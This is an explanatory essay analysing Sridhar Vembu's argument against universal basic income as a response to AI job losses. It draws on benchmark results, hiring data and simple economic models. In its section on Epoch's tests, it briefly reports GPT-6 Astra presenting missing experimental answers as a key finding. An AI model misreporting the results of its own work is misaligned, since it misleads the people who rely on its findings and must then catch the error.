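# Sridhar Vembu's case against universal basic income as an answer to AI job losses

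## What Vembu said in October 2026, and how he came to say it

Sridhar Vembu is an Indian engineer and businessman who co-founded the software company Zoho and is now its chief scientist. On 12 October 2026, he called universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, an "unimaginative and dystopian" vision in a post on the social network X. Some of the best-known technology executives favour such a payment as an answer to the job losses that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Vembu agreed that most intellectual jobs were in danger but still rejected the payment.

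He started as a wireless engineer at the chipmaker Qualcomm in San Diego and then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. In 1996, according to the newspaper DT Next, he founded AdventNet, which wrote software for companies that supply network equipment. The firm was renamed Zoho Corporation in 2009 and sells software that businesses use over the internet, for instance to keep track of their customers. Vembu moved to Tenkasi, in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, in 2019, and lives in a village. He thinks the kind of work done in such places will outlast that of the programmers he employs. When he moved from chief executive to the research post, he wrote that Zoho's future "entirely depends on how well we navigate the R&D challenge".

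### Basic income, cash transfers and job guarantees

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment of the same amount to every person, regardless of income and whether or not they work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among its champions, according to *Beyond Redistribution*, an LPE Project essay on automation and the politics of UBI. Advocates favor a UBI because it would help to "decouple subsistence from work", so that a person could buy food without first finding an employer.

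A cash transfer is any government payment in money. It may go only to some groups, such as widows or small farmers, or carry conditions, such as keeping a child in school. A UBI is a rare kind of cash transfer. A job guarantee, by contrast, is a public promise of paid work, at a set wage, to anyone in a defined group who asks for it.

In a village with a rice-mill owner and a landless labourer, a UBI would pay both the same sum each month. A cash transfer for poor households would pay only the labourer. Under a job guarantee, the labourer could demand work, perhaps clearing silt from an irrigation pond, and would earn a wage for each day worked and nothing for days at home. Vembu wants people to have jobs in conservation and care, which puts him closer to the job guarantee than to a UBI.

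### The post of 12 October

The Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, reported the post the day it appeared, and Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu Calls Universal Basic Income 'Dystopian'* (2026) is based on that story. Vembu wrote the post as AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, and he began with that subject. "Pure mathematics, the highest intellectual activity known to man, is falling to AI," he wrote, calling the moment deeply humbling. He added that he "would assume" most "intellectual jobs" (his quotation marks) were at risk, including much of software.

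He reasoned that if machines can do the most demanding thing human minds do, ordinary work in an office or software firm is not obviously safe. He presented this as an assumption and did not say when it would happen or how many jobs it would affect.

Vembu then said that, living in a village, he did not worry about what people will do. "Humans have infinitely many things to do," he wrote. He sorted them under four headings and gave examples: nature (restoring soil and water), nurture (raising children and caring for elders), culture (making music, sustaining festivals, sports and entertainment) and scripture (studying and practising spiritual traditions).

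People raised children, celebrated festivals and dug ponds long before anyone was paid to write code, mostly for little or no pay. If Vembu's case is to yield new kinds of work, they have to be new paid jobs in these old activities.

PTI reported that Vembu called UBI an "unimaginative and dystopian" vision of the intellect-worshipping modern man. The words about modern man were outside the quotation marks, so they may be Vembu's own or PTI's paraphrase. Either way, they explain his criticism. Someone who values intellect above every other human quality may think that once machines surpass it, there is nothing left for people except an allowance. Vembu objects that this person overlooks most of what people do.

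The exact wording of his economic claim is harder to establish. Rediff's editors placed a list of "Key Points" above the PTI story. In one, they attribute to Vembu the view that a future built on UBI "implicitly assumes monopolisation of production means", and that sovereign states can prevent this. The means of production are the things used to produce goods and services, which here would be AI systems, robots, data centres and land. In another, the editors write that the four kinds of activity can provide "purpose and income". Both points are the editors' summaries, and the passage PTI quoted on human activities doesn't mention wages. Still, there is little reason to doubt the summaries, because Vembu had made the monopoly argument in his own words several times before October, and in August he had spoken of paying people for these activities.

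The post seems to have drawn little direct reply in print, not counting comments under it on X. NDTV's *Zoho* (2026), the broadcaster's running list of stories about the company, has no headline on the post of 12 October. It does have headlines on the pay freeze that Zoho announced the next day, on Vembu's prediction on 28 October that religion will matter more after AI, and on a further post about jobs on 29 October. The critics whom the press quoted were responding to things he had written earlier in the year, but some of their objections apply equally to the October post.

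### From "magical AI" to "UBI hell"

Vembu had been working on the problem for at least three and a half years. The Week's *Indians can produce great AI, says Zoho CEO Sridhar Vembu* (2023) carried an early version of his argument on 3 April 2023 and described his posts as recent, so they date from the first days of April or shortly before. A fuller copy, titled *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, is on the Indian trading forum TradingQnA.

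In 2023, Vembu began with the extreme case in which AI eliminates all jobs. AI would then be producing every good and service people want, without human labour. Nobody complains that air is free, he reasoned, so free goods "need not be bad for us". People without jobs would have no income to pay for goods, but Vembu thought the severity of this problem depended on "who owns the magical AI" and whether monopolies "extract rent". A monopoly rent is the extra income a seller earns by holding prices above what competition would allow. If nobody could charge it, he thought, goods that cost almost nothing to make would be almost free, and the missing wages would matter much less.

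His model was UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, through which Indians pay each other by phone almost free of charge. He called it "a common digital good" and wanted AI to be treated the same way. He argued that policy makers should impose strict openness requirements on AI, and that if providers threatened to leave India, "we must call their bluff". He did not mention basic income. He was optimistic that people would have more time for friends and family, sports, music, dance and spiritual pursuits. In 2023 he presented these as things to do with free time and did not suggest that anyone would earn a living from them.

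Vembu applied the rule on monopoly to his own company too. In Outlook Business' *If Zoho Wants To Monopolise, Govt Should Not Allow Us*, he said the government "maybe should not allow us" if Zoho tried to corner the market or buy up its rivals. The undated report still calls him chief executive.

By 2025 Vembu saw a more concrete threat to programmers. Large language models, together with better tools, "could destroy a lot of software jobs", he wrote in a post quoted in UNI's *AI revolution threatens software jobs*, an agency report of 19 May, probably of that year. But in June 2025 he wrote that "we are nowhere close to" fully automating software, according to Business Today's *'If all software engineers are out of work'* (2025). He treated the end of programming as a thought experiment. If "all software engineers such as myself are out of work", he wrote in the same post, quoted in Open's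 *Sridhar Vembu warns of AI's impact on jobs, flags monopoly problem*, people would still have enough to do.

Vembu's June post described two ways people might afford the output of factories without workers. In the first, prices fall so far that goods are nearly free. Republic World's *Breathing Air Costs Zero* quotes him as saying that machine-made goods and software "would drop massively" in price. In the second, the work that people still want from other people becomes the well-paid work. He listed childcare, home-cooked meals, nursing, live music by local performers and forest restoration. The two can go together, because a household that spends almost nothing on manufactured goods has more left over for a nurse or a musician. The household still needs some income to start with, and Vembu left the source of that income to what he called the political economy. He said governments had to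 "crack down on monopolies, particularly tech monopolies", and he expected that at least one country would get this right.

So activities that had been pastimes in 2023 were premium professions two years later. In February 2026 they changed character again. Vembu was playing down fears of mass job losses in India that month, in an interview that Republic World's *'Is The Economy For Humans Or AI?'* (2026) covered on 18 February. In a post on X, however, he moved from incomes to self-respect. People whose sense of worth comes from the economic value they add, or from their "intellectual pretense (cough)", might find AI a serious challenge to it. According to NDTV's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Says AI Cannot Replace Purpose-Driven Professions*, he set against them people who do their work for its own sake:

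- those who care for children or the elderly, and teachers
- farmers who gave up well-paid jobs to farm
- forest rangers who serve out of love for nature
- priests who perform the daily rituals in empty temples
- classical musicians who go on playing to small audiences

The examples suit an argument about meaning but are awkward for one about livelihoods. The priest in the empty temple shows that a person can find a calling without a public, but he also has no congregation to support him. ThePrint's *India's CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* (2026) counted 173 comments under the post. One commenter said that creativity and care "are going nowhere". Another asked whether it was "hypocritical" to steer young people towards "low value" jobs while earning dollars through Zoho. Others raised the problem of livelihoods, arguing that the arts would dry up without funds and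 patronage. This objection addresses Vembu's argument, which could be sound even if he were a hypocrite.

Vembu's response in that debate is the most accommodating thing he has written about UBI. He wrote that if technology creates a surplus without creating jobs, how people come to consume it is "a question of political economy". One solution was for people to take up pursuits such as nature, nurture, music, sport and spirituality, which he called "avenues for people to keep themselves busy". The other was UBI. He expected some societies to choose the activities and some to choose UBI, while "still others will combine the two".

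He offered these as two ways to reach the same goal, but they solve different problems. He had asked how people would get to consume the surplus. Keeping busy doesn't solve that, because a person can spend all day caring for a grandmother or playing the flute and still have no money for rice. A UBI does solve it, but leaves open how people spend their days. On this reading, a society that combines the two solves both problems, while one that chooses activities alone still needs somebody to pay for them.

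Vembu soon dropped this even-handedness. Elon Musk had proposed a "universal high income", government payments large enough for a comfortable life. In April Vembu called the assumptions behind the proposal "dystopian" and argued that "merely enforcing existing anti-monopoly laws" would bring prices down, according to Business Today's *AI impact* (2026). He also said that people do not want robots to look after their babies or the sick, or to be their priests, a point he would rely on later.

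Meanwhile, his estimate of AI kept rising. In May he warned that the valuations of the largest technology companies looked like a bubble that could surpass that of the dot-com era, but this was a judgement about share prices. In July he claimed that AI would eventually reinvent and greatly improve every other technology, which is what the Hindustan Times headline *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu says AI is the 'only technology that will matter'* (2026) refers to.

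Jobs became an urgent question for Vembu in August. On the 2nd he wrote that India's real issue was work for its "massive cohort of youth", and that neither the IT industry, including Zoho, nor automated manufacturing would supply it. He accepted that automation makes goods cheaper, but asked how people would earn enough to buy them. Some believed the answer was UBI. According to Business Today's *IT industry isn't creating enough jobs anymore* (2026), he said that India already had elements of it and that "we call them freebies", the usual Indian word for the handouts that parties promise at elections. By the definitions above, an election handout of money is a cash transfer, and is a UBI only if everybody gets it. He expected political pressure "to do a lot more", and ended by asking, "Is there a better answer?"

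He gave his own two days later, in a post that Business Today's *Swiss teacher can buy an iPhone in days, Indian teacher needs months* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the way to avoid "the UBI hell" was first to build hard-to-copy technology through research, and then to create jobs in "Nature, Nurture, Culture and Scripture". Here the four headings are explicitly for jobs. But the "option to decently pay these jobs", he wrote, exists only in a region whose technology lets it trade on favourable terms. By August, then, he had said who would pay for the jobs, which he had not done in February, and had conceded that a place without such technology might not be able to pay for them.

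At the end of the month he criticized the profit motive. Business Today's *Profit-driven world is dystopian, says Zoho's Sridhar Vembu* (2026) reports his argument that the market stands on "a bedrock of human civilization, spirituality and culture" that is not itself market driven. He said that firms in the market, "companies like us", support that bedrock. This answers the February comment about patronage, since the patron is to be the profitable company. His argument also prompted a rebuttal in ThePrint's *Sridhar Vembu pursues profit. Why shouldn't farmers?* (2026). The article points out that Zoho's owners could have run the firm as a cooperative, paid the surplus out as wages or sold its products at cost, and no fund manager would have stopped them. They did none of these things. If farmers and teachers are to do without the profit motive while software owners keep it, people in the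 four kinds of work will depend on the generosity of those outside them, which resembles the dependence Vembu dislikes in a UBI.

Vembu had already called both Musk's cheques and a world run on profit "dystopian" when he applied the word to UBI in October. He probably thinks all three rest on a view of people as little more than producers and consumers.

Seventeen days after the October post, Vembu qualified his view of the danger. On 29 October he wrote that in "any job performed on the computer" one person with AI might do the work of ten, and that the risk was becoming more real. But he said this did not mean nine in ten would have no work. Businesses that could never afford a software engineer or a digital marketer might now hire one, according to IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026). If each worker produces ten times as much, the number of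 jobs holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. In August Vembu had doubted that an "over-saturated global software market" needed a lot more software. Both remarks can be true if existing customers have enough software and the new demand comes from firms that never bought any, but there would have to be a great many such firms. Vembu still expected a "painful rebalancing" across the economy and advised people to accept that it was coming and prepare.

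From 2023 to the autumn of 2026, Vembu held that the danger lies in who owns the machines, and that governments should stop anyone from monopolising them. His list of human activities hardly changed either. It included music, sport, family and spiritual practice in 2023, and he had added land and forests by 2025. But he went from treating the automation of intellectual work as a hypothetical to treating it as a working assumption. He did not mention UBI at first, then treated it as one legitimate choice among others, and finally described it as a "hell" to avoid.

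That second change may be less clear-cut than it looks from the dated posts. *The Future of Work*, an undated article on the website of Rishihood University in India, says Vembu opposes UBI as a sign of failure in economic systems. If the article is older than February 2026, he had been against UBI all along, and his tolerance of it that month was a brief concession in the middle of an argument. Or he may have hardened his position because UBI had begun to look likely, as he was predicting political pressure for it two days before he called it a hell.

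### The argument in five premises

Vembu writes short posts for a general public, and he has not set his case out in steps. It can be put as five claims:

1. Most intellectual jobs are at risk from AI.
2. People will always have worthwhile things to do.
3. Those things can provide a living as well as a purpose.
4. A future in which people live on a UBI assumes that somebody has monopolised the means of production.
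5. Sovereign states can prevent that.

Premises 1 and 2 are in Vembu's quoted words from 12 October. Rediff's editors wrote the October wording of premises 3, 4 and 5, but Vembu supports these premises in his own words in earlier posts, mainly those from June 2025, April 2026 and August 2026.

Vembu and those who want a UBI because of AI both accept premise 1. If it is false, AI does not make either remedy necessary. They disagree about the other four premises, and each of the two adjectives in Vembu's October post depends on a different pair of them.

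The charge "unimaginative" depends on premises 2 and 3. It means that advocates of UBI can think of nothing for people to do in an economy without office work except receive money. Premise 2 isn't enough to support this, because an advocate can agree that there will always be soil to restore and old people to care for, and add that a UBI would free people to do that work. The UBI is unnecessary only if the work pays a wage, which is premise 3. If premise 3 is false, Vembu's four kinds of activity become a reason for a UBI, because the people doing them would need another source of income.

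Vembu's use of "dystopian" depends on premises 4 and 5. In the arrangement he describes, a few owners hold the machines that make everything and charge more than competition would allow, and everyone else needs an allowance to buy from them. Premise 4 is that anyone who plans for a UBI has taken this arrangement for granted, and premise 5 is that no country has to accept it. Without premise 5, the arrangement might be just as grim, but it would also be unavoidable, and people living under it would have every reason to want the allowance.

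Either charge could be wrong without the other being wrong. Even if states cannot restrain the owners of AI, care and restoration might still be able to pay a decent wage. And if nobody can make a living from that work, a UBI may still be a sign that the economy has let a few firms take too much.

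## Whether AI is taking intellectual jobs

Vembu's claim that most intellectual jobs are at risk starts from pure mathematics, where AI had made news the week before he wrote. On the night of 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that one of its models had written. They contained full or partial solutions to about 372 open problems, and each proof took about three hours of computing time, according to Sidley's *Crossed Wires* (2026), a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. No mathematician therefore steered the work on those results after the prompt.

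Vembu's factual premise was correct. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had described a batch of results for which the model generated the mathematical arguments. Staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. By mid-September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. About 300 of the October results had also passed a formal check.

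### From proofs to office work

Vembu's next step is weaker, because he ranked jobs by how hard people find them and put mathematics at the top. A task that people find very hard can still suit a machine well if somebody can easily check the result. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, makes this distinction within mathematics. Producing and checking proofs has a clear objective, which is to establish whether a statement is true, and AI can speed up both. Digesting a proof, so that mathematicians understand it, is much harder to automate. Panidapu cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who calls that stage "subjective and human-paced".

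OpenAI's figures show how much it helps when answers are easy to check. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. That is a very good rate for mathematics, because most of the failures used little more than computing time. But if a manager asks an AI for eleven market analyses and only one is sound, no program can pick it out. She has to read all eleven and know the market well enough to recognise the good one, so she might as well have written it herself.

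Software lies between the proof and the market analysis, because a programmer can run code against a set of tests, but tests can't show whether the customer asked for the right feature. Skill at mathematics also doesn't fully carry over to software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into an index, which Lee broke down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found something similar with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. It came first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, but they still called it bad at software engineering.

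This weakens Vembu's inference more than his conclusion. The best model at mathematics is not the best at coding, but that does little to protect a programmer, since her employer can buy the model that codes better.

### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a closer measure of what worries Vembu. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human graders blindly compare the results with what a professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared at the end of October 2025. The record had reached 4.17% before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised it to 16.1% in July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that a newer model, running at high effort,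 scored 41.3% in November.

In about a year, the best agent's success rate on projects rose from 2.5% to just over 40%. Its work would still disappoint a client more often than not, but within months the 2.5% figure was badly out of date as a measure of the danger to jobs.

The benchmark is still a rough guide to a job at Zoho. Its categories include 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and video animation, which few business-software programmers do. A freelance project also comes with a brief and ends when the freelancer hands over a file, whereas a salaried programmer may spend much of the week working out what the brief should be. Only one product achieved the high score, and the other models in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

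AI did worse on Epoch AI's own test. Staff gave the models tasks that they do regularly themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

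GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes while running a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject had to catch this, and a supervisor who must look for such errors hasn't saved as much time as the 65% suggests.

In November, Hong tested six models and found that none met the standard for an Epoch employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index.

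So Fable 5.2 can match professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects and still fall short of Epoch's standard. This is partly because Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and decide what matters, while a freelance brief supplies more of that in advance. The scoring also differs. Epoch gives credit for each requirement a model meets, while the Remote Labor Index counts only whole projects. If Epoch had counted only whole tasks in October, the two leading models would have scored zero instead of 65%, because none of their work was good enough to accept without changes. The whole-task count is a better guide to whether a firm can do without the worker than the partial score, which is more useful for estimating how soon that might change.

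Epoch's result also understates what AI has taken over, because its staff removed basic chart-making from the test. Removing tasks once AI has mastered them leaves only tasks it can't yet do. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Vembu said that he "would assume" most intellectual jobs were at risk, which is a reasonable assumption for planning. The tests show models improving quickly on paid work, but not that AI can already do most office jobs from start to finish.

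### Why software firms stopped hiring

Vembu has also attributed the shortage of software jobs to causes that have little to do with whether AI can do the work. He has named four at different times, and they suggest different futures.

In the October post, workers lose their jobs because machines replace them. Salesforce, an American rival of Zoho, is a fairly clear example. Business Today reported in May 2026 that the company had cut about 4,000 support jobs and had said that AI agents were taking over some customer-service functions.

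On 2 August Vembu wrote that money for new employees "is now going to AI and data center costs", partly because servers and memory had become much more expensive. Large and mid-sized customers were also moving their own IT budgets to AI, according to Business Today. This shift can reduce jobs even if AI can't do anybody's work, as long as AI is expensive and hard for a company to go without. Cheaper AI should ease the pressure on hiring budgets, though it also speeds up the replacement of workers.

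In the August post, Vembu also blamed a market that already had enough software. He thought software was becoming a commodity business, in which growth slows and firms compete on quality, reliability and brand. Hiring in such a business would slow even without language models. AI probably makes the glut worse, because it helps every competitor produce more of what customers already own.

In May, Vembu had been even more sceptical. He wrote that companies blame job losses on AI because it is "convenient" and makes them look "visionary", and that the real cause was rising costs, which Zoho also faced. Other analysts pointed to firms that had hired too many people after the pandemic. If they are right, some of the jobs would have been lost even without AI.

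The usual statistics don't separate these causes. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI. Amazon, for example, said it was eliminating 14,000 corporate posts to run more leanly and move resources to AI, which sounds like a shift in budgets rather than replacement. The total overstates AI's effect if employers use AI as an excuse, though it can also miss losses because it leaves out companies that just stop recruiting.

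On 13 October, the day after the post on basic income, Vembu announced that Zoho's staff would get no annual pay rise. Kanchwala, in *Zoho Skips 2026 Salary Hikes As AI Costs Surge*, reports that the number of employees had not grown for 18 months and that Zoho would "work hard to avoid mass layoffs". Vembu apologised to employees, said the company was reinventing itself and expected the next three to five years to decide whether it succeeded. He blamed a fourfold rise in server prices, the company's growing use of AI, an uncertain market and a "challenging geopolitical backdrop", as Malik (2026) quotes him in *Zoho pauses pay hikes, trims marketing spend*.

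Most of these are complaints about cost, and the dates fit that reading. Zoho's workforce stopped growing in April 2025, eighteen months before October 2026, and before Vembu thought machines could replace its workers. In June 2025 he was still writing that the industry was nowhere close to fully automating software.

There is some sign of replacement now. Two days after the pay freeze, Vembu said that when AI lets a team shrink, Zoho retrains people to work on new products or help customers, according to Business Today's *Layoffs are ‘normal in SaaS’* (2026) (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent over the internet). Retraining protects people who already have jobs, but it doesn't create openings for anyone else. A firm of 1,000 people that loses 100 a year hires 200 if it is growing by a tenth, but only 100 if it has stopped growing. Openings halve without a single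 dismissal, and much of that loss falls on people looking for a first job. This was Vembu's worry in August when he wrote about India's young people.

Zoho sells its own products, so it doesn't represent the whole Indian IT industry. The large outsourcing firms mainly sell their employees' labour to clients abroad, who can buy fewer hours at the next renewal if they need fewer. Vembu's remark that the industry "has not created many jobs in recent years" is an employer's impression, and he gives no headcount to support it. Even total employment figures wouldn't show whether AI was the cause. If AI were replacing workers, junior hiring would fall in the jobs AI does best, such as routine coding and customer support, while other hiring at the same firms held up. A cost squeeze or a glut of software would reduce hiring more evenly.

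The case for basic income depends on why people can't find work. A graduate who can't find work because servers have quadrupled in price needs help until prices settle, and temporary unemployment support could provide it. A lifelong payment to everybody makes more sense if AI replaces workers and the old jobs don't come back.

### If one person does the work of ten

On 29 October, Vembu said that one person using AI might do the work of ten, referring to the replacement of workers. He expected new customers to appear as the cost of such services fell, according to Free Press Journal's *1 Smart Person Using AI Can Do The Work Of 10 People*. If one person did the work of ten, customers would have to buy ten times as much to save all the jobs.

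Suppose output per worker rises by a factor of g, and competition pushes the price down to 1/g of what it was. The quantity people buy then grows by a factor of g^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. For example, halving the price doubles the quantity if e is 1, with a smaller increase if e is below 1 and a larger one if it is above 1. Since each worker now produces g times as much, the number of workers is multiplied by g^e / g, or g^(e−1).

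For Vembu's tenfold gain, g = 10:

| Elasticity (e) | Amount customers buy | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316% |

The top row shows the outcome Vembu ruled out, with nine people in ten out of work. The elasticity must be above zero to avoid that outcome and at least 1 to avoid any loss of jobs. If existing customers buy no more software however far prices fall, companies that never bought it before would have to order nine times the industry's entire previous output to keep employment unchanged. Small Indian businesses may have a lot of unmet demand, but that would be an enormous amount for them to buy.

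A tenfold gain also requires each piece of work to take a tenth of the time it used to, including the parts AI can't do and the time spent checking the parts it can. If AI does the work that used to fill half of a programmer's hours, and she spends a tenth of her old hours reviewing its output, each piece of work takes 60% as long as before, so her output rises by two-thirds. While models still fail the way GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch, few jobs are likely to get near a tenfold gain.

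Prices also may not fall in proportion to the rise in productivity, because part of what customers pay now goes to servers and AI, and Zoho's costs for both have been rising. If output per worker rises tenfold but the price falls only to a fifth of its earlier level, then at an elasticity of 1 customers buy five times as much, which half the staff can supply. Saving every job would require an elasticity of about 1.4. Companies that can keep prices high after their costs fall also limit the growth in demand, so Vembu's worry about monopoly is relevant here too.

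The formula uses a single elasticity for the whole fall in price, but customers may respond strongly to the first cut and hardly at all to the last. A shop that buys its first website when the price halves doesn't want ten websites when the price falls to a tenth of the original. The formula also leaves out buyers' incomes. If AI puts many people out of work at once, they spend less, and demand can shrink even as prices fall, which is the question Vembu raised in August.

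It also doesn't show who gets the jobs, or when. Employment of 100% could mean that a programmer in Chennai loses her job this year and someone in another state finds one in five years. The "painful rebalancing" that Vembu expects could therefore happen even if the total never changes. g may also exceed ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold gain would cut employment to 10%, about a third of the level after a tenfold gain.

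### Whether there is a fixed stock of jobs

The calculation covers one industry. Economists who doubt that machines cause lasting unemployment usually look at the whole economy, where people who leave one trade can enter another that may not exist yet. The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal made this argument in April 2026 against Elon Musk's universal high income. He accepted that AI would cause dislocation but expected it to create new jobs in the medium term. Business Today reported him as saying that the classic mistake is to think that jobs and consumers' wants are finite. Modern economies already produce more than the richest person of 1800 could have imagined, so if wants were finite, there should be no work left.

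When asked which jobs he meant, Sanyal said nobody could forecast them, just as nobody in the late nineteenth century could have guessed what electricity would do. He prefers easy insolvency, flexible labour markets and investors willing to write off failed bets to a plan. If Sanyal is right, Vembu is too pessimistic about ordinary employment, and his list of things for people to do in villages is an attempt to forecast work that nobody can foresee.

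Sanyal's reply works well against the view that work runs out. It is weaker against the claim that machines will also do the new work, because unlimited wants guarantee unlimited work but not that people will do it. The machines of the last two centuries were narrow. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't keep the mill's accounts or repair itself, so a displaced weaver could move to other work.

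AI would break the historical pattern only if it learned new tasks about as fast as the economy creates them. If software can do a new job within a year of its appearance, few people will have time to train for it. AI would also have to be cheap and plentiful. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners do best to use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, even work that a machine could do better. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is the main reason to expect some human employment even if machines become very capable.

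AI doesn't meet either condition yet. Epoch's models struggled with the kind of open-ended tasks that make up much of a new occupation, and Kan and colleagues observe that for many tasks Fable 5.2 already costs more than the work is worth. But a year of results from the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly AI could come to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the price of computing, which has lately been rising for Zoho.

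The mathematician Po-Shen Loh thinks AI will produce a shortage of people. He was writing on Tao's blog in September, while thousands of mathematicians were signing declarations about AI and some economists were telling them to adapt. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. Loh then observes that no species has ever entrusted its future to a much less capable one, and concludes that human leadership matters in every field. He argues that in an industry that accepts the axiom, further progress in AI creates more necessary jobs than there are people to fill them, and that the shortage eventually forces AI to slow down.

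Some work of this kind already exists. Hong and colleagues found that a person still had to evaluate the models' output and fix each mistake. The more AI produces, the more people have to check, at least until it becomes reliable enough that they stop.

Loh's conclusion applies only to industries that adopt his axiom, which he says they ought to do. The cost pressure that Vembu describes gives companies a reason not to. If one software firm pays fifty engineers to supervise its AI and a competitor pays five, the competitor can charge less until something goes wrong. Loh's jobs would probably depend on a law, a professional rule or a customer requiring supervision. They would also need experienced people, and firms that have stopped hiring beginners are not training any. Loh shows at most that the work would be necessary, but not that anyone will pay for it. Vembu likewise still has to show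 that things worth doing can provide a living.

The answer to Sanyal also depends on pay, because a person can have plenty of work and still earn very little. Suppose an AI can draft a routine contract for 200 rupees. Unless clients insist on a human lawyer, nobody can charge much more than that for an equally good contract. At that price, a lawyer who drafts five a day earns 1,000 rupees. If the AI's price falls to 20 rupees, she earns 100 for the same work and could need another income, even if demand for contracts grows.

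## Whether a basic income presupposes monopoly

A lawyer who can charge only 20 rupees for a contract might still live decently if everything she buys gets cheaper too. Vembu relied on this possibility in April 2026 when he answered Elon Musk's proposal for a universal high income. His reply is the clearest statement of premises 4 and 5, that a future in which people live on a basic income presupposes monopoly and that states can prevent monopoly.

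Musk called cheques from the US federal government the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. New money usually pushes prices up, because people spend more on the same quantity of goods. Musk expected AI and robots to raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", so he saw no danger of inflation. This reasoning works for the average price, which halves if people spend twice as much money on four times as many goods. Individual prices can still rise. For example, robots can't add land to central Mumbai, so tenants with new cheques would bid against each other for the flats there.

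According to Business Today's *Sridhar Vembu challenges Musk’s no-inflation claim, calls ‘Universal High Income’ dystopian* (2026), Vembu said Musk's proposal assumed that AI would produce abundant goods with very little human labour and that prices would not fall. He disputed the second assumption, arguing that competition would force prices down unless governments let monopolies keep them high. Enforcing existing anti-monopoly laws would therefore replace the cheques. If that wasn't enough, governments could also reconsider copyright, which he described as a government-granted monopoly.

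The second assumption isn't really Musk's, since a promise of no inflation is compatible with falling prices. In July Musk told The Economist that deflation would be the main economic problem of the period and that money would stop mattering by 2036 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The investor Vinod Khosla, who favours a basic income, replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Musk and Vembu therefore agree that prices will fall, but disagree about whether people without wages will need a payment anyway.

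### What competition does for people who earn little or nothing

Suppose a basket of necessities costs 100 a month today, and AI cuts the cost of supplying it, including a normal profit, to 20. Competing sellers have to charge about 20, while a monopolist charges 60.

| Monthly earnings | Baskets at today's price (100) | Baskets from a monopolist (60) | Baskets from competing sellers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
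| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vembu is right about the person who earns 30. Breaking up the monopoly raises what she can buy from half a basket to one and a half, while a payment of 30 under the monopoly would raise it only to one. But someone who earns nothing can't buy the basket at either price. A government that expected perfect competition would still have a reason to pay him, so planning for a basic income doesn't require assuming monopoly pricing.

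Competition does make the payment cheaper. Under monopoly, the basket costs 60 per person, of which 40 is monopoly rent. With competing sellers, it costs 20. Defenders of basic income should therefore want Vembu's antitrust policy as well, and he can fairly object to any scheme that pays out the 60 and leaves the monopoly in place.

### Why prices stop above zero

Vembu could answer that the price would keep falling after it reached 20. In 2023 he compared the products of a fully automated economy to air, which nobody has to pay for. If the basket were free, the man with no earnings would not need a cheque.

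Air is free because one person's breathing leaves enough for everyone else. Rice needs a field, and a robot needs copper and electricity, no matter who or what does the work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, separate things that people can make more of, such as computers, power plants and factories, from things in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Machines can make the first group very cheap. But a field will cost at least as much as the next bidder would pay, and that bidder may want it for solar panels. This doesn't require a monopoly, because a thousand small landowners acting independently will each accept the best offer.

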